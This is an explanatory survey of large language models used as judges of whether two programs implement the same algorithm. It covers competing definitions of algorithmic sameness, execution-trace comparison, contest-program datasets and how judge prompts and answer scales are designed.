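# Language models as judges of whether two programs use the same algorithm, and how they are checked against human annotators

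## Programs, algorithms and model judges

An algorithm judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to decide whether two programs use the same algorithm, or to name the algorithm that one program uses. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers need such a judge because two programs can produce identical outputs in different ways. They use the verdicts to count how many methods a set of programs contains, to build datasets, and to train other models. No mechanical test supplies the right answer, so researchers check the verdicts against labels from human annotators, though few studies have done this for algorithm judges.

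### One problem, two algorithms, many programs

A problem defines which outputs are correct for each permitted input. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for getting from the input to the output. A program is a particular text, written in a programming language, that makes a computer carry out the method.

Take the problem of adding the whole numbers from 1 to n. One method goes through the numbers and keeps a running total. Another uses the formula n(n+1)/2, which comes from pairing the numbers off: the first and the last add up to n+1, so do the second and the second-to-last, and there are n/2 such pairs. In the language Python the two look like this:

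```python
def loop_sum(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total = total + i
    return total

def formula_sum(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

For n = 100, the loop and the formula both return 5050. The loop uses 100 additions, while the formula uses one addition, one multiplication and one halving. For n = 1,000,000, the loop needs a million additions and the formula still needs three operations. Few programmers would call these the same algorithm, and few would say that renaming `total` to `s` or rewriting the loop in C++ creates a new one. Cases in between are disputed, such as whether a loop that runs from n down to 1 is a different algorithm, and computer scientists have competing definitions of when two programs use the same algorithm.

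### Why tests and text comparison fall short

Programmers usually check a program by running it on test inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Such tests can give evidence of functional equivalence, which means that two programs give the same output on every permitted input. The loop and the formula are functionally equivalent, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, give the example of insertion sort and bubble sort, which return the same sorted list. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted, while bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order.

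Running time gives some evidence of which algorithm a program uses. At ten million additions a second, the loop would need more than a day for n = 10¹², while the formula would finish at once. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) generate large test inputs in *CodeContests+* to catch programs whose logic is correct but which run too slowly. However, timing can only distinguish algorithms whose speeds differ greatly, and a slow program may be an inefficient implementation of the fast algorithm.

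The other option that takes little compute is to compare the program texts. Simple measures count shared fragments or compute the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. A code embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a program. Similar programs are meant to get similar lists.

These measures can score two versions of the same algorithm too low and two different algorithms too high. Zhang and Lu used several of them to score 30 pairs of programs, on scales where 1 means identical. One embedding model gave 0.82 to two implementations of merge sort and 0.90 to a pair of different sorting algorithms. BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures shared word sequences, gave 0.23 to a recursive and an iterative version of bubble sort, and 0.38 to two different shortest-path algorithms. Another pair of programs plans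 a salesman's route through a set of cities, with one always moving to the nearest city and the other to the farthest. Their code differs only in the use of `argmin` or `argmax`, and a comparison of their grammatical structure gave 1.0. Zhang and Lu deliberately chose pairs that are similar in some of text, output and behaviour but not in others, so the scores show that such errors happen but not how often they happen in ordinary code.

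Edit distance fares no better on three examples from Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025), in *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*:

- Two programs that test whether a number reads the same backwards, both by reversing it as text, lie 52 edits apart. The algorithm judge called them similar.
- Two programs that test whether a two-digit number contains a 9 lie 55 edits apart. One looks for the character "9" and the other does arithmetic on the digits. The judge called them different.
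- Two programs that both use breadth-first search, which tries everything reachable in one move, then everything reachable in two, and so on, lie 743 edits apart. The judge called them similar.

No cut-off on edit distance reproduces the model's three verdicts. Those verdicts are not established facts, but anyone who finds all three sensible has to reject edit distance as a test of whether two programs use the same algorithm.

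Better embeddings may narrow the gap without closing it. *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) argues that no single notion of program similarity serves every task, and that each embedding favours some properties of code and drops others. Sohail and Ali (2025), in *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, note that whether two algorithms differ meaningfully is uncomputable in general, so no exact procedure could settle the question for every pair.

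Zhang and Lu's remedy is to run both programs and compare the partial solutions that each builds along the way, which works well on their pairs. But Jangra and Muresan (2026) object in *DivAlgo* that many contest problems have no intermediate solutions to compare. A language model doesn't need them, because it judges the two programs by reading them, much as a human reviewer would.

### What a model judge is

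A model judge has four parts: a prompt that states the task in ordinary language; the items to be judged, which the researcher's software inserts into the prompt; a fixed set of permitted answers; and a few lines of code that extract the answer, called the verdict, from the model's reply.

Lee and colleagues' judge, AlgoSim, is given a problem, an earlier solution and a new solution. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a small open model from Meta), has to write out its reasoning and then end with one of two set sentences, one for "similar" and one for "a novel approach". Given the loop and the formula, it should describe how each program works and end with the "novel approach" sentence. Only the final sentence counts as the pairwise verdict, which is the judge's answer for one pair of programs.

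*PRISM* (2026) uses the other common design, in which the judge sees one program at a time and picks its algorithm from a list. To make the list, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the algorithms in 1,000 model-written answers and merged the names into a pool of 39. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then matched each program to an algorithm in the pool.

Much of the work on model judges concerns correctness or quality, and its results do not necessarily carry over to judging whether two programs use the same algorithm. A correctness judge looks at one program. For instance, the prompt in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) contains a question and a student's Python solution, and tells the model to answer only yes or no as to whether the solution is right. The model never runs the code, but researchers can run it to check the judge independently.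 *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) ran all 900 programs in its benchmark for correctness judges through an automatic grader before including them. No such grader exists for deciding whether two programs use the same algorithm.

Swapping the order of two programs should not change a judge's verdict that they use the same algorithm. A quality judge, by contrast, typically picks the first or second answer as better, so its verdict should flip when the answers are swapped.

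Two programs can also use the same algorithm when only one of them is correct. Suppose a programmer writes `range(1, n)` in the loop by mistake and so leaves out the last number. The program now returns 4950 for n = 100 and fails its tests, but its method is still the running total. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) labels correctness and algorithm separately in model-written editorials, which are prose explanations of how to solve a contest problem. It first marks each editorial correct or incorrect, then labels only the correct ones by whether they follow the official approach or a different one that also works.

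### What the verdicts are for

Algorithm judges have three main uses. The first is measuring algorithmic diversity, which is how many distinct algorithms a set of solutions contains and how evenly the solutions are spread across them. Lee and colleagues measured this for human and model-written code and counted fewer algorithms in the models' code. The second is selecting pairs of programs for datasets. Jangra and Muresan used model judges to help choose two human solutions meant to differ in algorithm for each of 7,623 problems. Third, researchers can use judges to reward unusual solutions while training a model.

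Model judges are used in training because ordinary training can make a model's programs less varied. A common method has a model write several programs for a problem, runs them, and reinforces the ones that pass. *Beyond pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after such training on 2,745 combinations of model and problem. Variety, measured with the code plagiarism detector JPlag rather than a model judge, fell in 57.2% of the combinations and rose in 36.1%, and the average drop was modest.

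In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a larger model as a judge. The model in training makes eight attempts at each problem, and the judge groups the attempts by strategy. Each attempt's training signal is then multiplied by 1/f^α, where f is the size of its group and α, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly group size reduces the signal. For example, if seven attempts at x² − 5x + 6 = 0 use the quadratic formula and one factors the expression, then with α = 1 each of the seven keeps a seventh of its signal and the eighth keeps all of it. If the judge mistakes a cosmetic change for a new strategy, this rule rewards the model for making cosmetic changes.

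Hu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, physics and medicine, not on code. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards rarer strategies in programs for optimisation problems such as routing and scheduling. The model labels its program with one of three strategies, and fixed rules, not a model judge, check the label against the code, so changing only the label gets no extra reward. Neither study uses a model that judges algorithms to assign rewards for code, though this would be a small extension of their methods.

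### Where the programs come from

Most of the test material comes from competitive programming, in which contestants write programs to solve set problems in a limited time. A problem statement gives the task and the limits on the input. The contest website runs each submission on tests that contestants usually cannot see, with limits on running time and memory, and accepts or rejects it. Popular problems have hundreds of accepted programs by different people, so researchers can compare many solutions to the same problem that are all correct as far as the tests can show.

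APPS is one of two archives that recur in this research. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. It contains 10,000 problems from sites including Codeforces, AtCoder, Kattis and Codewars, with 232,421 human solutions in Python and 131,777 test cases. Of the problems, 3,639 are introductory, 5,000 are at the level of a job interview and 1,361 are at competition level. Lee and colleagues drew their problems from APPS.

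CodeContests+ has more submissions. Wang and colleagues built it from an older archive, CodeContests. They removed faulty or unsuitable problems, leaving 11,690 of 13,610, and rebuilt the tests. Only 67.1% of the old test inputs they checked obeyed the limits in their problem statements. CodeContests+ contains 4.36 million correct submissions, 1.73 million of them in C++, according to Jangra and Muresan, who built their dataset from it.

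Both archives draw on Codeforces and AtCoder, and their programs are short (18 lines on average in APPS), self-contained, and written to satisfy an automatic grader. Findings about judges on these programs may not hold for large software. The archives also count a program as correct if it passed the tests, even though it may still be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues inspected 12 model-written programs that had passed on problems with only two tests and found that 8 were wrong, though such cases made up less than 1% of the two-test problems.

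One of the problems that Lee and colleagues examined is similar to summing the numbers from 1 to n. The task is to count the three-digit passwords when each digit can run from 1 to N. One program computes N³. A second goes through all the combinations and counts them, and the judge labelled it a novel approach compared with the first. A third generates all the combinations with a library function and takes the length of the list. The judge labelled it "similar" to the first, on the grounds that both programs are based on counting the possible combinations. The human label was "different" in both cases, so the judge's second verdict was a false "same".

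The judge's reason is understandable, because both programs count passwords. But the judge compared what the programs are for, while Lee and colleagues wanted it to compare how they count. This raises the questions of what an algorithm judge should detect and how anyone can check that it does. The only reference is human opinion, and Lee and colleagues found that people do not always agree on whether two programs share their logic.

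## What it means for two programs to use the same algorithm

Whether a judge correctly decides if two programs use the same algorithm depends on the definition of sameness. Computer scientists have several definitions, which differ in granularity, meaning how large a difference must be for two methods to count as different algorithms.

### Five relations, from coarse to fine

All correct programs for a given problem are functionally equivalent, but under the strictest relation in the table, programs are equivalent only if they differ in nothing but their variable names. Each row gives a pair of programs that are equivalent under that row's relation and explains why they are not equivalent under the next row's.

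| Relation | A pair it joins | Why the next relation separates the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same function | Two programs that find the cheapest network linking a set of towns. One tries every possible network, the other keeps adding the cheapest useful link | Exhaustive search and greedy choice are different paradigms |
| Same paradigm | Mergesort and quicksort, which both divide and conquer | Mergesort merges sorted halves; quicksort splits the list around a chosen item |
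| Same core idea | Loops that add the numbers from 1 to n upwards and downwards | For n = 4 the running totals are 1, 3, 6, 10 one way and 4, 7, 9, 10 the other |
| Same intermediate states | Recursive and iterative bubble sort | The code differs in more than its names |
| Same code up to renaming | The summing loop with `total` or with `s` | Only a demand for identical text would separate them |

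A paradigm is a broad family of methods. Divide and conquer splits the input, solves the parts and combines the results. Dynamic programming solves each smaller version of the problem once and stores the answer for reuse. The core idea is more specific, such as which smaller versions to solve and how to combine their answers. Intermediate states are the partial results a program produces before its output. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm at roughly the level of intermediate states, as a set of execution traces, which are records of a program's steps. Under that definition, two differently written programs can express the same algorithm.

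The table assumes both programs are correct, because a faulty program can share its core idea with a correct one but compute a different function.

The criteria at the two ends of the table don't match what people mean by "algorithm". *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) uses the pair in the top row to show that "same function" is too coarse. Identical text is too fine, because adding a comment would then create a new algorithm. People disagree about the criteria in between.

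Software engineers have another vocabulary, from work on finding copied code. Type-1 clones differ only in layout and comments. Type-2 clones may also differ in names, constants and data types. Type-3 clones also have added, removed or changed statements. Type-4 clones do the same job with unrelated code.

These clone types do not correspond well to the table. Types 1 and 2 come close to "same code up to renaming", but `argmin` and `argmax` are names too, so the programs that visit the nearest and the farthest city are type-2 clones despite using different algorithms. Type 3 depends on how much the code was edited, and editing one statement may leave the algorithm unchanged or replace it. Type 4 is functional equivalence. It includes pairs that use different algorithms, such as the running total and the formula n(n+1)/2, and pairs that use the same one, such as recursive and iterative bubble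 sort. A collection of type-4 clones therefore cannot show whether a judge is right when it says two programs use the same algorithm.

Existing clone labels are also unreliable by their own definition of a clone. For *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025), two researchers rechecked 386 pairs that a benchmark had labeled as functional clones. They both accepted 19 pairs, both rejected 329, and disagreed about the other 38.

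### The argument that no single relation will do

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that captures when two programs express the same algorithm. An equivalence relation is reflexive (everything is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A), and transitive (if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C). Such a relation sorts all programs into classes that do not overlap, and each class could be an algorithm.

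In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky defines an algorithm, such as mergesort, as the set of all programs that implement it. He lists situations in which two programs count as essentially the same and so belong in the same set. The list covers only programs built in a few standard ways, and he doubts that it is complete.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no list could be. Their argument runs as follows:

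1. If algorithms are classes of programs, "same algorithm" must be one definite equivalence relation, whoever asks and for whatever purpose.
2. Competent people disagree about whether particular programs express the same algorithm.
3. A single person will answer differently for different purposes.
4. Even with the person and the purpose fixed, a chain of small changes can lead from one algorithm to another, so the person's judgements are not transitive.
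5. Therefore no equivalence relation captures the ordinary notion.

They argue this only for deterministic programs that work in small steps and do not interact with anything while running. The restriction strengthens their argument, because a relation that worked for all programs would also work for these.

Their main example of disagreement is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. The usual version repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, giving (48, 18), (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and (6, 6). Mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but one could call them different algorithms because the subtracting version is slower and a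 child who cannot yet divide could carry it out. A third variant, also called Euclid's algorithm, replaces the larger number with its distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller, above or below. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, so this variant reaches 6 in one step and skips 12.

Whether two programs count as using the same algorithm can depend on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose one program computes g(x) and a second computes f from the result. The obvious way to get f(g(x)) is to run the first program, store its output and pass it to the second. The alternative is to store nothing and rerun the first program from the beginning whenever the second needs a character of g(x). In the example that Blass and colleagues give, storing the output takes time proportional to the length of the input but may need a lot of memory. Recomputing needs very little memory, but its time grows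 with the square of the length. A programmer who is short of memory will call these different algorithms, while one with time and memory to spare may call the choice an implementation detail.

Disagreement is the weakest premise, since people also disagree about questions that have answers. The premise that sameness depends on purpose is stronger, but it still allows one relation for each purpose, and most replies have taken that approach. Yanofsky's follow-up, *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010), accepts that the choice of relation is subjective and studies what structure each choice produces. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) traces the idea of algorithms as classes of programs to the computer scientist Robin Milner, but assumes a family of relations that each capture the intuitive notion to some degree, rather than one correct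 relation. It defines one of these relations for a restricted kind of program.

This position is workable for anyone building an algorithm judge. The researcher chooses a relation that suits the purpose and writes it into the prompt. Someone studying which programs will run on a small device can count memory use as part of the algorithm, while someone studying creativity can ignore it. The judge's verdicts are then right or wrong relative to that relation, provided the human annotators used the same one. The fourth premise remains a problem, even for a relation with a fixed purpose.

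### A chain of small changes

Andreas Blass sorts exam papers by making small piles, sorting each pile by insertion and merging the piles in pairs. A simplified version of his method is a program that sorts 1,000 items by dividing them into piles of at most s items, sorting each pile by insertion sort and then merging the piles. The program is mergesort when s = 1, because a pile of one item needs no sorting, and insertion sort when s = 1,000, because there is only one pile and nothing to merge.

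Hardly anyone would say that the programs with s = 20 and s = 21 use different algorithms, and the same goes for every other step from s to s + 1. If sameness is transitive, 999 such steps make mergesort and insertion sort the same algorithm. But textbooks treat them as two algorithms, and mergesort needs fewer than 10,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 items, while insertion sort needs about 250,000 on average. The same argument applies to quicksort. Many implementations leave any part of the list with M or fewer items for a final insertion sort, and raising M one step at a time turns quicksort into insertion sort.

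One objection is that the chain starting from mergesort never reaches insertion sort, because a sorting program should work for lists of any length, and for any fixed s the pile program's running time on long lists grows roughly like mergesort's. Blass and colleagues concede this and point to a second chain that starts from insertion sort, with in-between programs that do half the work each way. The objection has less force for contest programs, because a contest problem states the maximum input size, so the chain is finite and does reach insertion sort.

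Someone who thinks each small change in a chain of programs preserves the algorithm, but that the first and last programs use different algorithms, has to deny that "same algorithm" is a transitive relation. Similarity is not transitive in general. In a series of greys, for example, each shade can look like its neighbour while the first looks nothing like the last. Pairwise verdicts of "same" may behave this way even when each one is reasonable, which makes it hard to sort programs into groups and count the groups.

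A judge that labels one program at a time, as in PRISM, cannot break transitivity, because two programs count as the same algorithm exactly when their labels match. But the label has to change somewhere along the chain, so the judge will treat one of those harmless steps as a change of algorithm.

Doubrovinski replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance. A series of transformations can turn one program into another, and each transformation must preserve the function of every program it could be applied to. A transformation's complexity is the length of its shortest description, and a series is as complex as its most complex transformation. The distance between two programs is the complexity of the least complex series that turns one into the other. Turning exhaustive search into a clever method may take a much longer description than renaming a variable.

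This gives degrees of difference, but it doesn't reproduce the intuition behind the chain. Under Doubrovinski's definition, two programs at the ends of a chain are never further apart than the largest single step, so small steps cannot add up to a large difference. Doubrovinski also proves that no program can compute the distance, even roughly, for functions defined on infinitely many inputs, so it can't be used as a practical check.

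### Written rules for "same core idea"

Most researchers who use algorithm judges want a definition near the middle of the table. The most explicit rules for one are in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studies how far written criteria can predict human preferences. One part of the study labels a contest program 1 if it and the official solution share the "same core algorithmic idea" and 0 if they do not.

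The labeller first strips out everything that many contest programs contain regardless of the problem, including library imports, fast input and output, input checks, debugging aids and compiler settings. If no algorithm remains, the label is 0. Pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, counts as an algorithm.

What remains decides the label. The pair stays "same" despite any of these differences:

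- The programs are in different languages.
- They test conditions that are algebraically equivalent, such as `x + 1 > y` and `x > y - 1`.
- They use interchangeable data structures in the same role.
- One uses breadth-first search and the other forward dynamic programming over the same set of states.

Forward dynamic programming and breadth-first search can be the same algorithm under different names. The dynamic program can fill a table of what is reachable in k moves from the entries for k − 1, and breadth-first search extends the same results in the same way.

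Two programs count as "different" if they differ in any one of paradigm, recurrence, or "asymptotic role". A recurrence is the rule by which a program gets each answer from the answers to smaller versions of the problem. "Asymptotic role" presumably concerns how the running time grows with the input.

The rules also name mistakes to avoid, and one of them is to answer "same" because both programs use dynamic programming. Consider the longest increasing subsequence: how many numbers can one pick from a list, keeping their order, so that each is larger than the one before? For 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 the answer is 3, for example 1, 2, 5. One program computes the longest such selection that ends at each position and gets 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. Its recurrence is

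L(i) = 1 + the largest L(j) among earlier, smaller numbers (or 1 if there are none).

Another program keeps, for each length, the smallest number that a selection of that length can end on. After reading the whole list, it holds 1, 2, 5. Both programs use dynamic programming, because they store answers to smaller problems and reuse them. But they store different things and update them by different rules, so the label is "different".

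Two programs don't count as using the same algorithm just because both sort. The rules also require them to sort by the same property, called the sort key, because the choice of key can be the central idea of an algorithm. Suppose two programs try to fit as many meetings as possible into one room. One sorts them by finishing time and the other by duration, and each then takes every meeting that still fits. With meetings at 1–5, 4–7 and 6–10, sorting by finishing time schedules two meetings. Sorting by duration schedules only one, because it picks 4–7 first, which overlaps both of the others.

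Spangher and colleagues relabelled 2,495 pairs of programs from the contest site AtCoder under these rules, and 8.9% of the labels changed. Although they call the rules strict, 169 pairs moved to "same" and only 54 to "different". They also tried a finer label, "same realization", but dropped it because they did not find it useful.

Applying the rules still takes judgement. Many textbooks would classify breadth-first search and dynamic programming under different paradigms, so the rules have to list that pair as an exception, and the list will omit other such pairs. But two people who disagree can at least identify the rule they interpret differently.

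### Comparing intermediate states

Zhang and Lu use the next row of the table and measure sameness automatically. Their method, BehaveSim, runs both programs on the same input and records each program's full or partial solution after every step. For a sorting program, this is the list in its current order, and for a route planner, it is the route so far. BehaveSim measures how different two solutions are with a distance between 0 and 1. For orderings, the distance is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the largest possible number of edits. For numbers, it is the difference divided by the largest possible difference.

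The two records may have different lengths, or one program may lag behind the other. BehaveSim therefore lines them up by dynamic time warping, a technique that keeps both sequences in order but can match one entry to several neighbouring entries in the other. It chooses the matching with the smallest total distance, DTW(X, Y), and computes

similarity = 1 − DTW(X, Y) / (length of the shorter sequence).

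For the loops that add the numbers from 1 to 4, one counting up and the other down, the running totals are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 4, 7, 9, 10. In the best matching, 1 and 3 are paired with 4, 6 with 7, and 10 with both 9 and 10. The differences are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 6. Dividing by the largest possible total, 10, gives 0.6, and the similarity is 1 − 0.6/4 = 0.85. The full method averages such scores over many inputs and starting points.

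Zhang and Lu tested the method on their 30 hand-made pairs, which they divide into types 1 to 4. These types are different from the clone types.

| Pairs | Text | Results | Steps | Mean BehaveSim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pairs: matrix multiplication with the loops in a different order; tree searches that take the left or the right branch first | similar | similar | different | 0.56 |
| 3 pairs: nearest or farthest next stop; packing items into bins with slightly different settings | similar | different | different | 0.73 |
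| 6 pairs, such as recursive and iterative insertion sort | different | same | same | 1.00 |
| 18 pairs: 14 of sorting algorithms and 4 of shortest-path algorithms | different | same | different | 0.46 |

All six pairs with the same steps score 1.00, and no other pair scores above 0.90, so a cut-off between the two values sorts all 30 correctly. None of the rival measures separates the pairs this well. One code embedding averages 0.90 on the pairs with the same steps and 0.99 on both groups with similar text but different steps. Full traces, which record every variable during the run, do not help either. They contain many changes that have little to do with the solution. When Zhang and Lu compared them with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, they got 0.61 for the pairs with the same steps and 0.86 for the first group in the table.

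The perfect separation is weak evidence for BehaveSim, because Zhang and Lu sorted the pairs by whether their steps match, which is also what BehaveSim measures. The test is also small, with only six matching pairs. BehaveSim can give low scores to programs that share a core idea. Two breadth-first searches of a tree, one taking the left branch first and the other the right, score 0.69 and count as different. The two matrix multiplications do the same multiplications and additions in a different order, because two loops are swapped, and they score 0.32. One pair of different sorting algorithms scores higher than both, at 0.79.

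The recording also affects the result. When Zhang and Lu dropped the second half of each record, the average for the sorting and shortest-path pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.64.

Running the code catches things that a reader can miss. Zhang and Lu found two route planners, both written by a language model, that look different but behave alike. The first has a formula for the future value of each city, but a bug sets that value to zero everywhere, which leaves only the distance. The second gives distance so much weight that nothing else affects the choice. Both programs therefore go to the nearest unvisited city. A judge that reads the first program may well describe the method its writer intended rather than what the program does.

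BehaveSim applies only to programs that build or improve a solution step by step. The formula n(n+1)/2 produces its answer directly, so it has no running totals to compare with the loop's. Applying the definition anyway, with 10 as the formula's only recorded value for n = 4, gives a similarity of −1, which is outside the scale. Jangra and Muresan give a contest problem with a similar difficulty. One solution simulates the process in an array, while the other uses binary lifting, which works out in advance where 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps lead and then makes a few long jumps. The two programs reach the same answer, but they have no kind of partial solution in common.

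### Hard cases

Breadth-first and depth-first search can differ by a single character. Both keep a list of places still to visit. Breadth-first search takes the oldest entry and depth-first search the newest:

```python
place = waiting.pop(0)   # breadth-first
place = waiting.pop()    # depth-first
```

Zhang and Lu treat breadth-first and depth-first search as different algorithms. Whether that is right depends on the problem. If the problem is to count the squares of a maze that are reachable from the entrance, the order of visits doesn't matter, because both programs visit each reachable square once. One could defend calling them the same under the written rules, because the two lists are interchangeable data structures in the same role. If the problem is to find the shortest way out, the order matters, because breadth-first search first reaches the exit by a shortest route, while depth-first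 search may first reach it by a longer one and has to keep searching. The judge therefore needs the problem statement as well as the programs.

Recursive and iterative dynamic programming are easier to treat as one algorithm. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program starts from the number it needs, calls itself to compute the two before it, and stores every result. An iterative program starts from the smallest number and works upwards. *The Invisible Lottery* (2026), which studies how incidental cues in a prompt steer a model's choice of algorithm, lists these as separate options, but under the written rules they count as the same because they use the same recurrence. Both programs store the numbers in the same order, so comparing those numbers would also show a match.

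If the recursive program doesn't store earlier results, it uses the same recurrence as the iterative program but computes the same numbers repeatedly. For the 50th Fibonacci number, it makes about 40 billion calls, while the iterative program does 49 additions. Because the recurrence is the same, anyone who says the two programs use different algorithms has to base that on running time.

A change of data structure can raise the same problem. The recurrence L(i) for the longest increasing subsequence needs the largest value of L among earlier, smaller numbers. A program can scan all the earlier numbers, or it can keep the values in a tree that finds the largest in a few steps. For a list of 200,000 numbers, the scan takes about 20 billion comparisons and the tree takes a few million steps. The programs share the recurrence and the role of the data structure, which favours "same", but their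 running times grow at different rates, which favours "different". In a contest, only the second program would finish within the time limit. If the programs differ only in using two equally fast kinds of tree, they clearly count as "same" under the written rules. Jangra and Muresan grade differences instead of making an all-or-nothing choice, and they count a change of data structure alone as weak diversity.

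The two programs that look for a 9 in a two-digit number are a different kind of hard case. Lee and colleagues' judge said they use different algorithms, but under the written rules they probably use the same one, because for every permitted input, the text contains the character "9" exactly when one of the digits equals 9. The text search also relies on digit arithmetic that the Python code does not show, since a computer turns a number into text by dividing by ten and taking remainders.

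Blass and colleagues met this problem with Euclid's algorithm. On a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer, the natural way to divide numbers written as rows of strokes is to subtract repeatedly, so the dividing and subtracting versions of the algorithm become the same program. They concluded that one has to compare algorithms at the level of detail people use to describe them, and chose a notation that allows this. A language model that reads Python compares programs at the level at which programmers wrote them, where a text search and a sum on the digits look like two different ideas.

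## How a judge is built: prompts, answer scales and ensembles

After choosing a definition of "same algorithm", a researcher has to decide which programs to send to the model, how much of each to include, how to word the question and how to interpret the reply. Each of these decisions can change a verdict, even with the same model and definition.

### From a set of programs to a verdict

Researchers usually begin by discarding programs that fail the tests, because a wrong program with an unusual method would otherwise count as a new algorithm. In an example from *PRISM*, one model wrote 256 programs to compute the nth Bell number, which is the number of ways to divide n things into groups. The paper counts ten types of algorithm among them, but only three of those types appear in the 29 programs that were correct.

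The drawback is that a study then needs many correct programs per problem, which favours easy problems. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, wanted 20 correct programs per problem from each model. In a trial, about half of the answers to the easiest Codeforces problems were correct, but fewer than 10% of the answers to harder ones were. They therefore used only the easiest level, and still had to collect 100 answers per problem from GPT-4 and 200 from Claude 3 Sonnet to get 20 correct programs for every problem.

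The next step is to clean the code. Models often surround a program with explanation, so Lee and colleagues keep only the first block marked as code. Comments inside the program are harder to deal with, because a comment such as "sort by finishing time" helps a reader recognise the algorithm but may describe something the code doesn't do. In *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?*, Chon, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed comments before comparing programs by shared text or by embeddings, but their instructions to a model judge include comments in what it should compare.

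Long programs also cost more to judge. Jangra and Muresan put only the first 4,000 characters of each program into their pairwise prompt. Many C++ contestants paste the same long block of shortcuts at the top of every program, so this limit can keep the shortcuts and remove part of the algorithm.

The researcher then decides whether to include the problem statement in the prompt. Lee and colleagues include it for AlgoSim, and Jangra and Muresan leave it out. Without it, the model has to work out the problem from the code. Including it may make the model more likely to mistake a shared purpose for a shared algorithm. In the password example, AlgoSim wrongly answered "same" based on a purpose that the two programs share because they solve the same problem. Lee and colleagues did not test whether leaving out the problem statement would have prevented the mistake.

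Another decision is whether the model should give its reasoning before or after its verdict. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so the written reasoning can influence the verdict only if it comes first. AlgoSim puts the reasoning first. Its replies usually restate the problem, describe how each solution works, compare the two and then give a verdict. Jangra and Muresan ask for the rating first and a one-sentence justification second. The order matters less for models that reason privately before they start the visible reply. Chon and colleagues ask only for a score, so nobody can see how the model arrived at it.

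Written reasoning helps a researcher find mistakes, but a sensible verdict can come with a faulty explanation. For the two programs that test whether a number reads the same backwards, AlgoSim's explanation was that the first converts the number to text by reversing it. That program reads the number as text and never converts it.

Finally, the researcher's software has to extract the verdict. For AlgoSim, it can search the reply for one of the two fixed closing sentences. Jangra and Muresan use JSON, a text format with named fields, as does *PRISM*, so the software can read the field that holds the rating or label. The software also needs a rule for replies that don't fit the format. If it searches only for the "similar" sentence and counts all other replies as "different", garbled replies make the programs look more diverse than they are.

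### Three wordings of the pairwise question

The three pairwise judges differ most in the answers they can give. In the table, "complexity" means how running time grows with input size, and a greedy method takes the option that looks best at each step.

| Judge | Answer | Meaning given in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chon and colleagues | 5 | An exact copy, including comments and spacing |
| | 4 | Trivial changes, such as new variable names; same structure, logic and algorithm |
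| | 3 | Same core logic and algorithm, with simple changes such as a different kind of loop |
| | 2 | Same core algorithm, but heavily modified, with blocks of code moved or removed |
| | 1 | Entirely different logic, structure and representation of the data |
| Lee and colleagues | similar | Uses "similar logic" to the previous solution |
| | a novel approach | Anything else |
| Jangra and Muresan | identical | Same algorithm, data structures and complexity; only the style differs |
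| | variation | Same core algorithm with minor variations, such as recursive and iterative versions of one dynamic program |
| | distinct | Meaningfully different approaches, such as dynamic programming and a greedy method, or brute force and an optimised method |
| | very distinct | Fundamentally different algorithms, with different complexity classes or theoretical foundations |

Chon and colleagues gave their scale to GPT-4 and called the score "plagiarism". The name suits the scale, because four of its five levels describe programs that share an algorithm and differ in how much someone has edited the code. Only a score of 1 means that the algorithms differ. They average the scores, which mixes these two kinds of difference. If half the pairs in a set are exact copies and the other half use entirely different algorithms, the average is 3. The average is also 3 if every pair uses the same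 algorithm with a different kind of loop.

Some pairs don't fit any score on the scale. The route planners that go to the nearest and the farthest city cannot score 4, because their logic differs, but they don't fit the description of a 1 either, because their structure and data are the same. The model still has to choose a number, and the prompt doesn't make clear which one.

A year later, Lee, Chon and others replaced the scale with AlgoSim's yes-or-no question. This removes the problem with averages, but the prompt neither defines "logic" nor gives examples of similar and different pairs. Without a fixed standard for how similar the logic must be, the model may apply a different one to each pair. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree on whether breadth-first and depth-first search are the same logic.

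The phrase "a novel approach" is another ambiguity. Under the instructions, it covers every solution that isn't similar to the previous one, even one that uses a standard textbook method, which nobody would call novel in ordinary English. The prompt also labels one program the "previous solution" and asks for a classification of the other, even though their order shouldn't matter.

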